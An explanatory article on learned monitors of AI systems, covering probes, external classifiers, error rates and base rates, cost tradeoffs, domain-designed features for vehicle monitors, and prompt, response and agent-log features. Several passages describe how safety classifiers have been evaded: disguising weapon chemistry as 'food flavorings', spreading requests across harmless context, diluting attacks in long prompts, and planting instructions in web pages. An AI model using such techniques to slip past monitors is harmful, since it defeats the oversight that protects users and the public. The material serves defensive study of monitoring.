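# Learned monitors of AI systems: choosing their features and trading accuracy against cost

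## What a learned monitor is and how its errors and costs are counted

A learned monitor is a trained classifier that watches another AI system as it runs and scores how likely it is that something is wrong. The monitored model may be a chatbot, a software agent that sends email and moves files, or the vision system of a car or aircraft. Engineers train the monitor on past cases labeled harmless or harmful, then run it on new, unlabeled cases.

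*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, found that engineers monitor input data, model behaviour, infrastructure and responsible use, sometimes by hand and sometimes with no person involved. A learned monitor does one part of this work. It gives a risk score to individual cases, such as one exchange with a chatbot or one landing.

### From observations to an action

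*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines the monitor as a function that maps a sequence of observations to a number between 0 and 1, called the risk. In the paper's example, an autonomous plane approaches a runway with vehicles on the ground. The monitor receives noisy camera readings and estimates the probability that the plane will come too close to a vehicle during the landing. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the plane can abort.

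People choose the threshold separately from the score. Some monitors have no score and output only yes or no, a distinction that *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) draws for monitors of image classifiers. With a score, an operator can make the monitor stricter without retraining it, by moving the threshold, and the person who receives a warning can see how unusual the case was.

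Operators also choose what happens when a score exceeds the threshold. A chatbot's operator may block a reply or cut it off partway. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, describes classifiers that score a reply as it streams to the user and stop it as soon as the score gets too high. Other monitors escalate the case to a monitor that uses more compute, write it to a log, or hand control to a simple controller that engineers trust to bring a vehicle to a safe state.

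The action that follows a flag determines how useful a correct flag is and how much harm a wrong one does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) study detectors that score the record of each finished agent session and send suspicious ones to an analyst. A correct flag then reveals a hijacking too late to stop it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) let the first classifier guarding Anthropic's Claude models flag a good deal of harmless traffic, because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

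Hand-written rules, such as one that blocks any plan that deletes a database, are an older way to do the same job. A rule needs no training data, and anyone can read why it fired. But it covers only what its author foresaw, and a broad rule flags many harmless cases. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark on agents that go rogue, includes a guard that matches fixed patterns and a language model that acts as judge. The pattern guard caught 86% of the rogue cases and flagged 78% of the harmless ones, while the language model caught 95.4% and flagged 5.6%. This result is for one pattern guard, and a narrower one would probably flag fewer harmless cases but miss more rogue ones.

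A monitor can also combine rules with a learned score. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for agents that use tools, applies its rules first and doesn't run the learned scorer on plans with two or more critical violations. If a plan has exactly one critical violation, the score determines whether the system blocks it or asks for confirmation. If a plan has none, the score can still trigger a request for confirmation.

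Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge current training techniques not robust enough against people who set out to defeat them. A monitor adds a separate check without changing the model, and engineers can retrain it on its own schedule. Most developers want both the training and a monitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this defence-in-depth, meaning several independent layers of safeguards, so that the others still hold when one fails.

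### What a monitor reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which updates the numbers using the text so far. The model runs one forward pass, meaning one trip through all the layers, for each new token it writes. The list of numbers that a layer computes for a token is called an activation.

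A feature is any quantity computed from the observations and given to the monitor as input. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as an input variable to a machine learning model. Examples include the distance from a plane to the nearest truck, the number of database steps in an agent's plan, and each number in an activation.

Two kinds of monitor for language models come up constantly. A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on the monitored model's own activations. In the simplest version it multiplies each number in the activation x by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

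score = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, which would raise a flag at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. An external classifier, by contrast, is a separate language model that reads the text and judges it. Engineers either fine-tune it for the task (train it further on examples) or just give it written instructions.

Every trained monitor is exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it processes in use. Kramár's team found that a simple probe trained on short prompts missed about 14% of short attack prompts in testing, but 99% of attacks that the researchers had placed in very long prompts. The probe averaged its score over all tokens, so a few harmful lines had little weight among long stretches of ordinary code.

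### Counting errors when harm is rare

A monitor makes a false positive when it flags a harmless case and a false negative when it misses a harmful one. Four rates are calculated from the counts of these errors.

| Rate | Definition |
|---|---|
| False positive rate | Harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases |
| False negative rate | Harmful cases missed ÷ all harmful cases |
| Recall | Harmful cases flagged ÷ all harmful cases (one minus the false negative rate) |
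| Precision | Harmful cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged |

Names for a monitor's error rates vary. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that serve as monitors, calls the false negative rate the miss rate and the false positive rate the false alarm rate.

Unlike the other three, precision depends on how common harm is. If 100 of 1,000,000 chatbot exchanges are harmful, a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only 90 of its roughly 1,090 flags are right, so its precision is about 8%. Overall accuracy hides this low precision, because the monitor still classifies about 99.9% of exchanges correctly. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly.

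| Recall | False positive rate | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 38% |

Perfect recall barely moves precision. A tenfold cut in the false positive rate lifts it from 8% to 47%. The general formula, which Abbasi's team also uses, shows why. With π for the share of cases that are harmful (the base rate), R for recall and F for the false positive rate:

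precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, there are about F / (πR) false flags for each true one, or about 11 in the example. For half of all flags to be right, the false positive rate must fall to roughly the base rate times the recall, which is 0.009% here.

The last row of the table is there because lowering the false positive rate usually involves a tradeoff. If the engineers do it just by raising the threshold, the monitor also misses more. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that a guard model, an external classifier for unsafe text, had an average recall of 44.1% at a false positive rate of 2%, 38.8% at 1% and 33.7% at 0.5%. Lowering the false positive rate from 2% to 0.5% therefore reduced its catches by about a quarter. A team needs a better monitor to lower one error rate without raising the other.

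Results from agents resemble the invented example, but with far higher error rates. One detector trained by Abbasi and colleagues had 77% recall and a 19% false positive rate. If 2% of sessions contain a successful attack, an analyst who audits 1,000 sessions gets 203 alerts, of which about 15 are real. Precision also depends on the kind of harmless session. At the same attack rate, it was 12% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 4% when all were hard cases that the detector more easily mistook for attacks.

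So a precision figure is hard to interpret without its base rate, and published base rates differ enormously. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8%, an estimate of the share of malicious queries among real user queries, but acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often a model misbehaves. *StepShield*'s test set has a similar base rate of 8.1%, and 60% of its language-model judge's alerts on that set are correct. On the million exchanges above, where one in 10,000 is harmful, the same judge would raise nearly 600 false alerts for each true one.

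To set thresholds for the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the researchers fixed upper limits on the false positive rate and then looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of error rates, in which a percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a percentage point of missed attacks. In the example above, this weighting would still count one missed attack far more than one false positive, because a percentage point of false positives is 10,000 exchanges and a percentage point of recall is a single exchange.

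### What a design costs

Besides making errors, a monitor uses computation and memory and adds delay. Computation is the most visible of these. Kramár's team points out that running a second language model of comparable ability on every exchange can double the cost of the service. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI says the monitoring it added to its model Astra takes significant computation. Memory can be the tighter limit, since a monitor has to fit on hardware that is already busy, and the activations of very long prompts take up a lot of memory during training. Delay matters because a user has to wait while the monitor checks a reply, and a warning in a vehicle may be useful only within a fraction of a second.

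Each false alarm causes problems, both for the person whose harmless request the system refuses and for the people who handle the alarms. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) lists wasted time and money, overloaded staff, falling trust and alarm fatigue, in which people start to overlook true alarms because there are so many false ones.

The cost of human review is easy to underestimate. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the 1,090 flags in the worked example take about 91 hours, or about an hour for each of the 90 harmful exchanges caught. With a false positive rate ten times lower, the same 90 catches take about 16 hours. At some volumes, a more expensive monitor saves enough in reviewers' time alone to cover its extra cost.

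Engineering time is the hardest item to estimate. Someone has to collect and label examples, build the software that extracts the features, and revisit the thresholds when the traffic changes.

### Comparing designs: the Pareto frontier

When monitors have several kinds of cost, there is seldom one best monitor, but there are often some that nobody should choose. Three invented monitors, all set to a false positive rate of 0.1%, illustrate this.

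| Monitor | Harmful cases missed | Cost per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $10 |
| B | 10% | $400 |
| C | 15% | $900 |

Monitor C misses more than B and costs more, so B dominates it, however bad a miss is. The choice between A and B depends on how bad a miss is. With 100 harmful exchanges in a million, B catches 20 more than A for an extra $390, or $19.50 per additional catch. That is cheap if the harm is help with a weapon, but perhaps not if it is a rude joke. A and B make up the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that no other design beats on both accuracy and cost.

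The frontier depends on which costs the table includes. If delay mattered and C answered in a tenth of B's time, C would be back on the frontier.

Cunningham and colleagues compared three designs on computation, refusals and robustness. The first ran a single large classifier over every exchange, and the second used a smaller classifier to pass about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. The two-stage design needed less than a fifth of the single classifier's computation, partly because of newer models and a more efficient pipeline. It refused 0.036% of production queries against 0.038%, and testers who tried to break it found serious weaknesses at practically the same rate, so it dominates the single classifier. The final system, with a probe as its first stage, needed even less computation and was harder to break, but it refused 0.050% of queries, so neither it nor the two-stage design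 dominates the other. The robustness ranking is uncertain because it rests on only two serious weaknesses for the single classifier, five for the two-stage design and one for the final system.

### Why features matter to accuracy and to cost

A monitor's features limit its accuracy. If two cases have identical feature values, a classifier gives them the same score, however large it is and however much data it learned from. Attackers have exploited this against classifiers that read only a model's reply. They told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which can make the reply look innocent to a reader who hasn't seen the prompt. Suppose 50 such replies have identical features and one of them is disguised chemistry. A monitor that reads only the reply can do no better than score each one at 0.02, so any threshold flags all 50 or none. Giving the monitor the prompt as well can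 separate them.

Skurka and colleagues state the same limit formally. Their ideal monitor, which has the smallest mean squared error, returns the average risk over all the situations that could have produced the observations. Even this monitor can be wrong about a particular landing, because it has only the vehicles' perceived positions, not their true ones.

The classification itself often takes very little compute. The scorer in *NEXUS* is a weighted sum of nine numbers, including the length of the plan, the count of network steps and whether any step is irreversible. Software can read these numbers directly from the plan, so they take little compute to obtain. An external classifier also ends in a small calculation, but it first has to run the whole text through its own language model, which uses nearly all the compute. A probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed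 to write its reply, so it needs several orders of magnitude less compute per token than even a small external classifier. Probes require access to those activations, so a company that rents a model over the internet and receives only text has to get its features another way.

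## Features designed from knowledge of the domain

Skurka and colleagues describe the system in their landing example with two sets of variables. System variables, such as the true positions of the plane and the trucks, determine whether a landing is safe. The monitor receives only observation variables, such as the perceived positions. A domain-knowledge feature is one that people choose or build using what they know about how the system works. They look for observations that carry a lot of information about the system variables that matter.

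### The best that a set of features allows

Skurka's team starts from the true situation. A path π is the sequence of states that the system has gone through, and the risk function r(π) is the probability that the system breaks its safety rule within the next h steps. The monitor receives only a trace τ, the sequence of observations. The ideal monitor M*, the one with the smallest mean squared error, therefore weights the risk of each path by the path's probability given the trace:

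M*(τ) = Σ P(π | τ) · r(π), summed over all paths π

A monitor M is cautious if M(τ) ≥ M*(τ) for every trace τ, meaning that it never gives a lower risk than the ideal monitor M*. Caution alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that always returns 1 is cautious. The goal is therefore to find the cautious monitor whose scores are closest to the ideal ones on average.

An invented example shows how features limit even the ideal monitor, M*. A truck stands at the edge of a runway. In nine cases out of ten, the driver is waiting for the plane to land, and the risk is 0. In the tenth, the driver is about to cross, and the risk is 1. The camera image is the same in both states, so M* returns 0.1 for both, with a mean squared error of 0.09. A threshold below 0.1 flags every truck, and a higher one flags none.

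A new feature can raise this ceiling. Suppose the plane also receives a signal showing whether the control tower has cleared the truck to cross, and the signal is right 90% of the time whether or not it has. M* now returns 0.5 when the signal shows a clearance and about 0.01 when it doesn't. A threshold between these values catches 90% of the crossing trucks and flags 10% of the waiting ones, and the mean squared error falls to about 0.055.

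A monitor can also get the missing information by waiting, since a truck that starts to roll produces different readings a second later. This is one reason to give a monitor the whole trace instead of only the latest reading. But a later warning leaves the plane less time to abort.

### Interval hidden Markov monitors

Computing the ideal monitor requires the true probabilities, which nobody has for a real airport. Skurka and colleagues approximate them with a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM has states that the monitor can't observe directly, a probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a probability of each observation in each state.

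Experts define the model's structure by identifying the relevant variables, whose combinations form the states, and using knowledge such as Newtonian physics to work out which transitions are possible. For example, a truck can't jump from one end of a runway to the other, so experts can exclude that transition without any data.

Simulated runs then supply the probabilities, as intervals rather than single numbers. Every interval starts almost as wide as possible and narrows as data come in. Suppose that 10 earlier samples put the probability that a waiting truck crosses in the next step between 0.2 and 0.6, and that the truck then crosses in 16 of 40 new samples. The update treats the old interval as 10 samples' worth of evidence:

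new lower end = (10 × 0.2 + 16) / (10 + 40) = 0.36

new upper end = (10 × 0.6 + 16) / (10 + 40) = 0.44

If the new frequencies fall outside the old intervals, the method can give the old evidence less weight, so that the intervals move faster.

The monitor considers every HMM whose probabilities fit within the intervals and reports the highest risk that any of them gives for the trace. For the waiting truck, with a horizon of one step, it reports 0.44. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, the true model is one of those HMMs, so the monitor may report a higher risk than the ideal monitor but never a lower one. Given the right states, the intervals converge on the true probabilities as the number of samples grows.

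Ordinary sampling narrows the intervals quickly for common situations and slowly for rare ones. The researchers therefore calculate both the lowest and the highest risk for sample traces. If there is a large gap between these values, they simulate more runs from the states that the trace passes through or leads to. This saves data on some problems but makes little difference on others. It requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which isn't possible with real traffic.

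### How the model-based monitor compared

The researchers tested the method on simulated landings, on a pair of robots in which one observes the other, and on a game of snakes and ladders. They compared it with two model-free monitors, which learn a risk score without a model of the system. One was a regression, and the other combined a neural network with conformal prediction, a statistical method for checking how far the network's outputs can be trusted.

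Leaving aside the largest landing problems, the interval monitor missed fewer unsafe cases than the ideal monitor at every threshold on all benchmarks but one, a game with some variables removed. It can miss fewer because it overstates risk. This also causes extra false alarms, but its false positive rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's. Both model-free monitors were much less accurate. An ordinary HMM with single probabilities, trained on the same number of samples, understated the risk for almost half of the traces on one robot benchmark, usually by a small amount.

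The comparison favours the model-based monitor in several ways. It started from a list of the states and possible transitions, which the model-free monitors didn't have. That list could be exactly right because the benchmarks are themselves Markov models. Other researchers had designed the conformal method for systems whose motion isn't random. The results are good evidence that correct expert knowledge helps, but weaker evidence about what happens when it is only roughly correct.

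Greater accuracy also took more time. The table gives the times for one of the robot benchmarks, with 2,161 states, traces of 12 observations and a horizon of 20 steps.

| Monitor | Training time | Time per risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | about 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | about 345 s | 1.6 ms |
| HMM | about 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Interval HMM | about 110 s | 20 ms |

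The interval monitor took more than 6,000 times as long as the regression, but it could still produce 50 estimates a second, which is probably enough for a landing. Skurka's team did not try to optimise the speed of its monitors, and only the conformal method used a graphics processor, so the ratios could change.

Model size is a more serious problem. On a landing model with 10,760 states and a simplified version of a 21,520-state model, every method produced scores far from the ideal monitor's. The run on the full version didn't finish within 12 hours. The researchers suspect that they stopped the training too early and that unsafe runs were too rare in these models, but draw no firm conclusions. Since adding variables multiplies the number of states, experts can't simply include every variable that might matter.

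### Operational design domains

Engineers often know more about the conditions that cause problems for a system than about how it moves. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which using a component doesn't endanger the system. For a lane-keeping network, this domain might be dry roads in daylight with no car closer than 10 metres.

Writing such a list by hand is difficult when the component is a neural network that nobody can inspect. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes how to learn the boundary from simulations instead. Its example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing plane is from the runway's centreline. A safety rule might forbid the plane from being more than 2.5 metres off the centreline for more than 10 time steps.

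The engineers begin with features with a plain meaning, such as the weather, the time of day, the plane's speed and the skid marks on the ground. A simulator draws random combinations of these features. In one program, it rains a third of the time, and the plane starts up to 8 metres to either side of the line. Each run produces a trace and a record of whether the plane broke the rule, so no expert has to label the cases.

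Engineers can read every variable in a simulator, but they must drop those that a plane can't observe reliably in use. Torfah and colleagues also suggest leaving out the camera images and the network's own output, even though both are available. A monitor that used them could fail in the same conditions as the network.

The engineers also decide how much history to include and how far ahead to predict. A plane recovers from a small patch of skid marks, but a long stretch of them may push it off the runway, so a useful feature has to cover several readings. The engineers label each series of readings by what happens a few steps later, because the pilot or a backup system needs time to take over.

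After these steps, the training data may contain identical traces with opposite labels. Torfah and colleagues propose resolving these conflicts before training because some learning methods behave unpredictably on contradictory data. If there are many conflicts, engineers can also conclude that the remaining features don't contain enough information and that a different learning algorithm won't help.

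A year later, *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) applied this kind of learning to a driving case study. Its monitor predicts from a sequence of observations whether a vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain, and is refined with counterexamples, cases that the current monitor gets wrong. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, argues that earlier work did not express the domain directly in numbers and had no general way to monitor learning-based driving systems. A learned monitor with a risk score is one way to fill that gap, though the simulator's accuracy limits the accuracy of the score.

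### Choosing a controller from the context

When conditions fall outside the operational design domain of one component, the vehicle can sometimes keep driving by switching to another component that handles them well. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a monitor that chooses among several neural-network controllers for a car. If none of them is safe enough, the monitor switches to a slower but reliable fail-safe controller.

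The context ξ is a list of numbers that describe the current conditions. For each controller c, the monitor learns a list of weights θ and predicts the probability that the controller will break the safety rule:

P(violation | c, ξ) = σ(θ_c · ξ)

Here σ is the same function that turns a simple probe's total into a score between 0 and 1. The monitor picks the controller with the lowest predicted probability. If even that probability exceeds a limit ε, the fail-safe takes over.

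Suppose controller A has a constant of −4, and heavy rain adds 2 while an intersection adds 1.5. Controller B has a constant of −3, and heavy rain subtracts 1 while an intersection adds 0.5. With ε set to 5%, the monitor would choose as follows.

| Conditions | Risk with A | Risk with B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, straight road | 1.8% | 4.7% | A |
| Heavy rain, intersection | 38% | 2.9% | B |
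| Clear, intersection | 7.6% | 7.6% | Fail-safe |

An engineer can read the reason for each choice from the weights. For example, rain multiplies the odds that A breaks the rule by e², or about 7.4.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the lane-keeping task, each context combined one of 14 pairings of weather and time of day, whether the car was at an intersection, and the distance to the car ahead in five bands, for a total of 140 contexts. A harder task with pedestrians and more traffic added the distance to the nearest pedestrian, which raised the total to 700. Each monitor trained on 1,000 simulations. The training algorithm chose the combinations of context and controller for which its predictions were most uncertain.

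The monitor helped most when each of the 15 controllers had learned from its own narrow set of conditions. Averaging the controllers' outputs, the usual way to combine them, broke the safety rule in more than half of the lane-keeping runs and almost 90% of the runs on the harder task. Choosing a controller by context improved the share of safe runs by around 30%, even without the fail-safe. With the fail-safe, and with up to 30% unnecessary switches to it allowed, the share reached about 80% for lane keeping and 70% for the harder task.

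When the researchers tested the same controllers in conditions that none had trained on, every method broke the rule in more than half of the runs without the fail-safe. When all the controllers had trained on the full range of conditions, averaging was slightly better than the monitor at lane keeping, again without the fail-safe. Context features are therefore most useful when the components have different strengths. If all the components fail in the same conditions, the features mainly help the monitor switch to the fail-safe.

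The logistic monitor's simple formula needed little data and took 4.51 microseconds per decision, against 204.61 for a neural network doing the same job on an ordinary processor. The neural network also performed worse with the same amount of data when the controllers had narrow training. The researchers prove that the logistic monitor's choices approach the best possible ones as the number of simulations grows, assuming the formula describes the true risk.

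A check on four controllers showed a limit of the features. The monitor reliably identified the right controller for clear conditions but was inconsistent in heavy rain at noon and at sunset. Those two contexts are very similar, and the two controllers did almost equally well in them, so the confusion probably did little harm. It would do more harm if two contexts produced similar sensor readings but only one was dangerous for the chosen controller.

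### What coordinates added in a gridworld

Comparing otherwise similar monitors with and without a single well-chosen feature shows most clearly how much that feature helps. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) makes this comparison for monitors that check whether an environment still matches the model engineers built of it. An alarm means that safety guarantees based on the model may no longer hold, which doesn't imply that harm is near.

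In the simplest example, an agent moves left or right along a line of cells. According to the model, each move has between a 65% and an 85% chance of succeeding, and otherwise the agent slips the other way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%.

The monitor detects this by tracking a number, called its wealth, that starts at 1. At each step it sets a payoff for every possible outcome and multiplies its wealth by the payoff of the outcome that occurs. The payoffs must be fair, meaning that their expected value is at most 1 under every probability the model allows. For a move to the right, a payoff of 1.1 for success and 0.4 for a slip is fair, because the highest expected value is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. In the real wind, these payoffs make the wealth grow by about 4.5% per step in the long run. If the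 agent always moves right, the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps and the monitor raises an alarm. When the model is correct, the probability that the wealth reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs.

The features determine which payoffs the monitor can learn. Kurečka and colleagues compared several sets of features on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that chose to move left 90% of the time.

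| What the payoffs depend on | Average steps to an alarm |
|---|---|
| The current cell, the action and the next cell, learned separately for each transition | about 2,100 |
| The model's predicted probabilities | about 1,200 |
| The predicted probabilities and the coordinates of the cells | about 350 |
| The true wind, known in advance (for reference) | about 130 |

The slowest monitor's input contained all the necessary information, but the monitor had to learn the wind's effect separately in each cell. Coordinates let a monitor combine evidence from different cells, because a shift to the right changes the coordinate by the same amount everywhere.

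Without coordinates, a monitor can even fail to detect the wind. Slips occur in 5% of moves to the right and 45% of moves to the left. If the agent chooses the two directions equally often, the average is 25%, the same as the rate at the centre of the model's range. A monitor whose only features are the predicted probabilities can't tell the two directions apart, so it can't detect the wind however much data it has.

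The main test used 25 gridworld cases, on lines of up to 1,250 cells and grids of up to 20 by 20. The researchers pooled the 7,220 runs in which a reference monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm. The monitor with coordinates detected nearly twice as many of these runs as the same kind of monitor without coordinates. It detected 3.0 times as many as a monitor based on how well the predictions scored, and 5.6 times as many as the one that learns each transition separately. Compared with each of these monitors, it missed at most four runs that the other detected. On runs that both detected, it was typically about three times as fast or faster.

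These gains didn't come from using more inputs, since on a line the monitor with coordinates had two features and the version without them had three. But the test suited coordinates unusually well, because the simulated wind had the same direction and strength everywhere. If the wind blew only in certain corridors, a linear function of the coordinates would describe it less well, and the advantage would probably shrink.

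### What expert knowledge saves and where it fails

Designed features reduce the data a monitor needs because people supply structure that it would otherwise have to learn. In the longest line world, a monitor that learns each transition separately has to learn almost 10,000 of them, while the coordinate monitor learns two weights. This matters most for rare or dangerous events, such as near-collisions, because collecting thousands of real examples would be slow or unsafe.

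Features designed from domain knowledge also make alarms easier to understand. When a warning includes its reasons, such as heavy rain and an intersection, an engineer can check them, and an operator who disagrees can see which input to question. This advantage follows from the design, but these experiments didn't measure whether people respond better to such warnings.

Designing features from domain knowledge saves data but takes expert time, which is harder to count. These papers report samples, simulations or seconds, but not the hours people spent choosing variables, ruling out transitions and writing simulation programs. Some of that work must be repeated for a new aircraft or a new airport. Software can select among candidate features automatically, but a person still has to write the list of candidates.

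Leaving out a variable is the most dangerous error. When Skurka's team hid some of the system variables from the learner, accuracy generally fell and the convergence guarantee no longer applied. In the reduced snakes-and-ladders game, the interval monitor gave some traces a lower risk than the ideal monitor did, so it was no longer cautious. This problem can't be detected from the monitor's output, because the intervals narrow as samples accumulate whether or not the list of variables is complete.

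Assumptions about how the variables combine can also be wrong. In the contextual monitor's formula, each condition adds a fixed amount to the total. If rain is harmless on straight roads but dangerous at intersections, the formula can't represent that without a separate feature for rain at an intersection. An expert who knows about this interaction can add the feature in minutes, but one who doesn't may never discover the interaction from a modest number of simulations.

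The experiments all took place in simulation, where the researchers set the rules. A real car has to measure the rain and the distance to the next vehicle, and errors in those measurements carry over into the risk score. The approach therefore suits vehicles and robots that have few important variables, all of which sensors can measure reliably. Developers of software agents can count database steps or network calls in an action log, but nobody can list in advance every variable that makes text harmful.

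Engineers can check some of their assumptions while the system runs. A mismatch monitor like that of Kurečka and colleagues could run alongside an interval HMM and raise an alarm when the observations no longer fit the HMM's intervals. The monitor would need well-chosen features of its own, because it would miss any mismatch that leaves those features unchanged.

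## Features taken from inputs, outputs and action logs

A monitor for a chatbot or a software agent usually reads the text itself instead of a short list of designed variables. A monitor outside the model can read the messages that pass between the user, the model and any tools the model uses. Developers who run the model themselves can also give the monitor the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act.

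### What each input reveals and when

| Input | Available | Reveals | Hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Before the model writes anything | What the user asks for | Whether the model will comply |
| Response | While the model writes | The content that could do harm | Any meaning that depends on the prompt |
| Prompt and response together | While the model writes | What the response means in context | The model's reasons, and other conversations |
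| Written reasoning | Usually before the answer or action | Plans and reasons | Influences that the model doesn't write down |
| Tool call | Before the tool runs | What the agent is about to do | Why it is doing it |
| Tool result | After the tool has run | What happened, and what the agent read | Effects that the tool doesn't report |

A monitor that reads only the prompt can stop a request before the model starts to respond. But it gives a question about a poison the same score whether the model would refuse it or answer it in full. A monitor of the response reads the text that would do the harm, but if it scores that text as it streams, the user has already read the beginning by the time the score exceeds the threshold.

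For agents, the tool call is the last chance to prevent an action. The system has to hold each call until the score is ready, which delays every step. A tool result arrives too late to stop the call that produced it, but it can explain the next one. For example, an attacker may plant instructions in a web page or an email to redirect the agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes this attack in its tests. If an agent makes a payment after reading such a page, a monitor that reads only the tool calls can't determine whether the instruction came from the user or the page.

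Some intentions become clear only over many messages. OpenAI describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, although the whole conversation can. It also has a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. Giving a monitor more context therefore reveals some harm it would miss in single messages, but the monitor then has more text to process.

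### Separate classifiers against one exchange classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared two ways of showing a monitor the prompt and the response. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier that read only the prompt and another that read only the response. Testers found attacks that spread a request across a larger, harmless-looking context, and attacks that made the response hard to interpret without the prompt. These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

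The replacement is an exchange classifier, a single classifier that reads the response in the context of the prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, then the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The software keeps the classifier's computation on the prompt, so the classifier doesn't have to process the prompt again for each batch.

To compare the systems, Anthropic offered bounties to people who could find one strategy that worked on eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a serious failure of the system if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The researchers set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

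| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 |
| Serious failures per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Reported time to find those attacks | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Refusals in production | 0.073% | 0.038% |
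| Relative compute | 100 | 150 |

The failure rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the two systems had the same true failure rate, an average of 3.7 of the 15 failures would fall among the exchange classifier's queries, because that system received 24.5% of all queries. The probability of two or fewer would be about 0.25 (the one-sided p-value of a conditional binomial test), so chance could easily produce a gap this large. The test also assumes that the failures are independent, and they may not be if one tester found several related attacks.

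The discovery times also favour the exchange classifier, but they add little evidence because testers reported their own hours and the 100-hour figure comes from a single attack.

The two systems also guarded different models. Cunningham's team doesn't expect this to matter much, because earlier work at Anthropic found that a guarded system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. The difference in the classifiers' size is harder to dismiss. The earlier system read prompts with Claude Haiku 3.5 and responses with a smaller model, while the exchange classifier reads both with Claude Haiku 3.5. Using the larger model to read responses accounts for the 50% increase in compute, and it may also account for part of the improvement. Isolating the effect of context would require giving the same classifier the response with and without the prompt.

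Context should still help, as in the earlier example of disguised chemistry. The exchange classifier also refused about half as much production traffic, but each system's refusal rate comes from its first week in production, and the mix of requests may have differed between those weeks.

### From action logs to states

An agent's log can contain hundreds of messages. Engineers can compute a few numbers from the order of the actions instead of having a language model read every message. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) does this by turning logs into a finite-state machine, a diagram of states and the steps between them.

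The software first gives each message an activity label, such as "search" or "edit". For many agents, the label is the name of the tool. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, the researchers grouped 175 raw commands into seven categories. Deciding which commands belong together requires domain knowledge.

The current state is the latest activity. If an agent receives a request, searches, edits, searches again and then executes the code, both searches lead to the same state, so the diagram contains a loop from search to edit and back. The software counts how often each activity follows each state across all recorded runs. It drops any step that occurred only once, unless that step was the only way out of a state. The resulting machine has one state for each activity plus a starting state, for a total of 25 states for SWE-agent.

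The counts also give a measure of how unusual each step is. With C(q, a) for the number of times activity a followed state q, C(q) for the total number of steps out of q, and A for the number of activities:

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (C(q) + A)

surprise = −log₂ P(a | q)

Suppose agents executed the code after 75 of 100 edits and never submitted their work directly after an edit. With 24 activities, the probabilities are 76/124 and 1/124. Executing the code has a surprise of 0.7 bits, and submitting has one of 7 bits.

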